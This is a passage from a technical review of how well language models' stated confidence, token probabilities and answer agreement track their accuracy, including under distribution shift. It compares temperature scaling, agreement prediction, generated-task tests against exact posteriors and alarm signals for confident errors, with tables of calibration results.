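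This suggests that the model has information about its accuracy that it does not use when stating its confidence. The angle alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular directions can still carry correlated signals. Miao and Ungar also changed the activations, which gives stronger evidence that the second direction affects what the model writes. Moving Llama-3.1-8B's activations along this direction raised its average stated confidence on mathematics from 45% to 86%, and moving them the opposite way lowered it to 18%.

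They use the accuracy signal to correct the stated confidence, and report that this improves calibration by a factor of four to seven. But the correction can be no better than the signal it uses, and the probe results on code show that such a signal can fail on a new kind of task.

### Token probabilities and agreement under shift

Temperature scaling, the standard correction for token probabilities, divides the model's raw scores by a constant τ before turning them into probabilities. A τ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a temperature chosen on one dataset suits another. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions.

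| Model | No correction | Temperature from other data | Temperature from matching data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The correction worked for all four models when the data matched, but made calibration worse for two of them when the data did not match. Fine-tuning can also make token probabilities less well calibrated. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama3-8B's calibration error was lowest early in fine-tuning and then rose, while its accuracy improved only slightly.

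Measuring agreement between a model's answers requires no labels, but it takes many responses per question. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, reduce this number by learning to predict agreement from the model's activations. They sample two responses to each of a few hundred unlabelled questions and record whether the answers match. One comparison is weak evidence about a single question, but the average over many questions with similar activations estimates how often such answers agree. A new question then needs only one response.

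They tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. For the shifts below, they calibrated on some languages, mathematics datasets or question-answering datasets and tested on others of the same kind. The figures are average ECEs.

| Confidence measure | New languages | New mathematics dataset | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
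| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Predicted agreement | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 responses | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Predicted agreement was better than token probabilities and stated confidence under every shift, though only slightly better than token probabilities on mathematics. Agreement among 100 responses was best throughout. It has no fitted correction to become outdated, but it still measured correctness much less accurately on factual questions than on mathematics.

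Zollo and colleagues prove that their predictions become calibrated to agreement as the number of unlabelled questions grows. The guarantee doesn't cover correctness, and it doesn't hold under shift. The calibration error for correctness can be as large as the error for agreement plus the gap between agreement and correctness, and this gap is large for a model that repeats the same mistake every time. More samples from such a model repeat the mistake, just as more draws from a network that reproduces the exact posterior in case A give the same interval, which is too narrow.

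### Generated tasks as a form of simulation-based calibration

SBC works because a simulator supplies the true parameter along with each dataset. A program that generates questions with known answers allows a similar test of stated confidence:

1. Draw a hidden state from a known prior, and evidence from a known likelihood.
2. Write a prompt that describes the prior, the likelihood and the evidence.
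3. Ask the model for an answer and its confidence.
4. Compare the confidence with the truth or, if possible, with the exact posterior probability.
5. Repeat with many generated tasks.

Suppose a language model is told that θ follows N(0, 1), that a reading follows N(θ, 1) and that the reading was 1, and is then asked whether θ is positive. The exact posterior is N(0.5, 0.5), so the right confidence in "yes" is 76%. A model that states 95% is overconfident by 19 percentage points, whether or not θ was positive in this case. A test that used only whether each answer was right would detect this overconfidence about 74% of the time with 20 such tasks, at a false-alarm rate below 5%. Comparing the stated confidence with the exact posterior on each task also detects a model that always states its average accuracy, which the expected calibration error (ECE) would miss.

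Like SBC, this test uses only generated data. A model that always states 90% confidence passes if it is right on 90% of the generated tasks, even if it is right on only 60% of the questions users ask. In the CALIBER results, the larger model had an ECE of 0.022 on mathematics and 0.399 on SimpleQA, so a developer who tested it only on mathematics would have missed the miscalibration on SimpleQA. A program can easily generate arithmetic problems with their answers, but it can't supply facts that its author doesn't have.

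When the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihood, the test also checks only the calculation. In case A, the generated readings would have exactly the noise the prompt describes, so a language model that calculated perfectly would pass but could still be overconfident about the real instrument. As with ordinary SBC, the test's author can build in a mismatch, but only one they already suspect.

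### A comparison with exact posteriors

Dixon ran a test of this kind in July 2026, using phrase probabilities instead of stated confidence. The test has 520 scenarios, each with three possible states and a known exact posterior. Two small OpenAI models, which Dixon calls GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.0-mini, had to choose between three response codes, and Dixon compared the probabilities they assigned to these codes with the posterior.

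The raw probabilities were a poor guide to uncertainty. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly they were spread, had almost no correlation with the entropy of the exact posterior (−0.001). A linear correction to the log odds, which Dixon fitted on 240 scenarios, raised the correlation to 0.742. On 100 new scenarios, regions meant to contain the exact posterior 90% of the time did so 94% of the time for one model and 90% for the other.

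The probabilities could be used to estimate the posterior, but only after a correction that required known posteriors. The scenarios for fitting and testing also came from the same generator, so good coverage was shown only for scenarios of that kind. After a paraphrase, the corrected estimates stayed within Dixon's tolerance in 94% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. These figures fell to 71% and 81% when the evidence came before the definitions of the states, although the information was the same.

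Repeating the question would not have revealed the errors. Over five repetitions, at least 98% of the squared error came from the part that stayed the same each time. (The settings were deterministic, which leaves little room for variation.)

In a separate experiment on 200 short market commentaries, Dixon compared phrase probabilities with stated probabilities. The state with the highest phrase probability was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the state with the highest stated probability. The phrase probabilities also had a better Brier score. Dixon scored both against manually checked labels, so the experiment doesn't show how far stated confidence is from an exact posterior.

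### Raising an alarm on one answer

A user can't check a new answer with the ECE or the Brier score, because computing either one requires knowing the correct answer. Like the generative predictive p-value, they describe a labelled set. For a single unlabelled answer, the user has only the confidence signals.

An alarm for low stated confidence is easy to set up, but it does not catch confident errors. Catching those requires a second signal that contradicts the first, such as a model giving the same answer in only half of its attempts despite a stated confidence of 95%. Agreement among a model's answers is the most promising second signal in the experiments by Zollo and colleagues. Without a shift, its average AUROC with 100 responses was 0.836, compared with 0.655 for token probabilities and 0.635 for stated confidence. However, Zollo and colleagues scored each signal separately and did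 not test disagreement between two signals as an alarm.

The advantage is smaller against a model trained to state its confidence, and gaining it can require generating many tokens. The table shows results from Li, Wu and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B, with the average number of tokens the model must generate before the confidence is available.

| Confidence measure | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, factual questions | Tokens, mathematics | Tokens, factual questions |
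|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.80 | 0.75 | 9,549 | 1,685 |
| Trained confidence, stated after the answer | 0.85 | 0.67 | 840 | 122 |
| CoCA, stated before the answer | 0.73 | 0.70 | 10 | 10 |

CoCA produces its confidence number before the model answers, so a system could use it to pass a hard question to a stronger model. The number can't reflect a mistake in the answer that follows. A probe also takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's activations, which providers of commercial models usually don't give.

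Agreement misses errors that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 40 are wrong, half of them because of fixed misconceptions. Even if agreement flags the other 20 errors and no correct answers, 20 of the remaining 80 answers are wrong. Their accuracy is 75%, still well below the stated 90%.

No unlabelled signal can rule out such errors without further assumptions, by the identification argument for classifiers. A user can estimate how common they are by checking a sample of answers, as in the earlier tests with 20 labelled cases, as long as the sample comes from the questions the model will be used to answer. All these experiments used small models, so the sizes of the errors may differ for the strongest current models.
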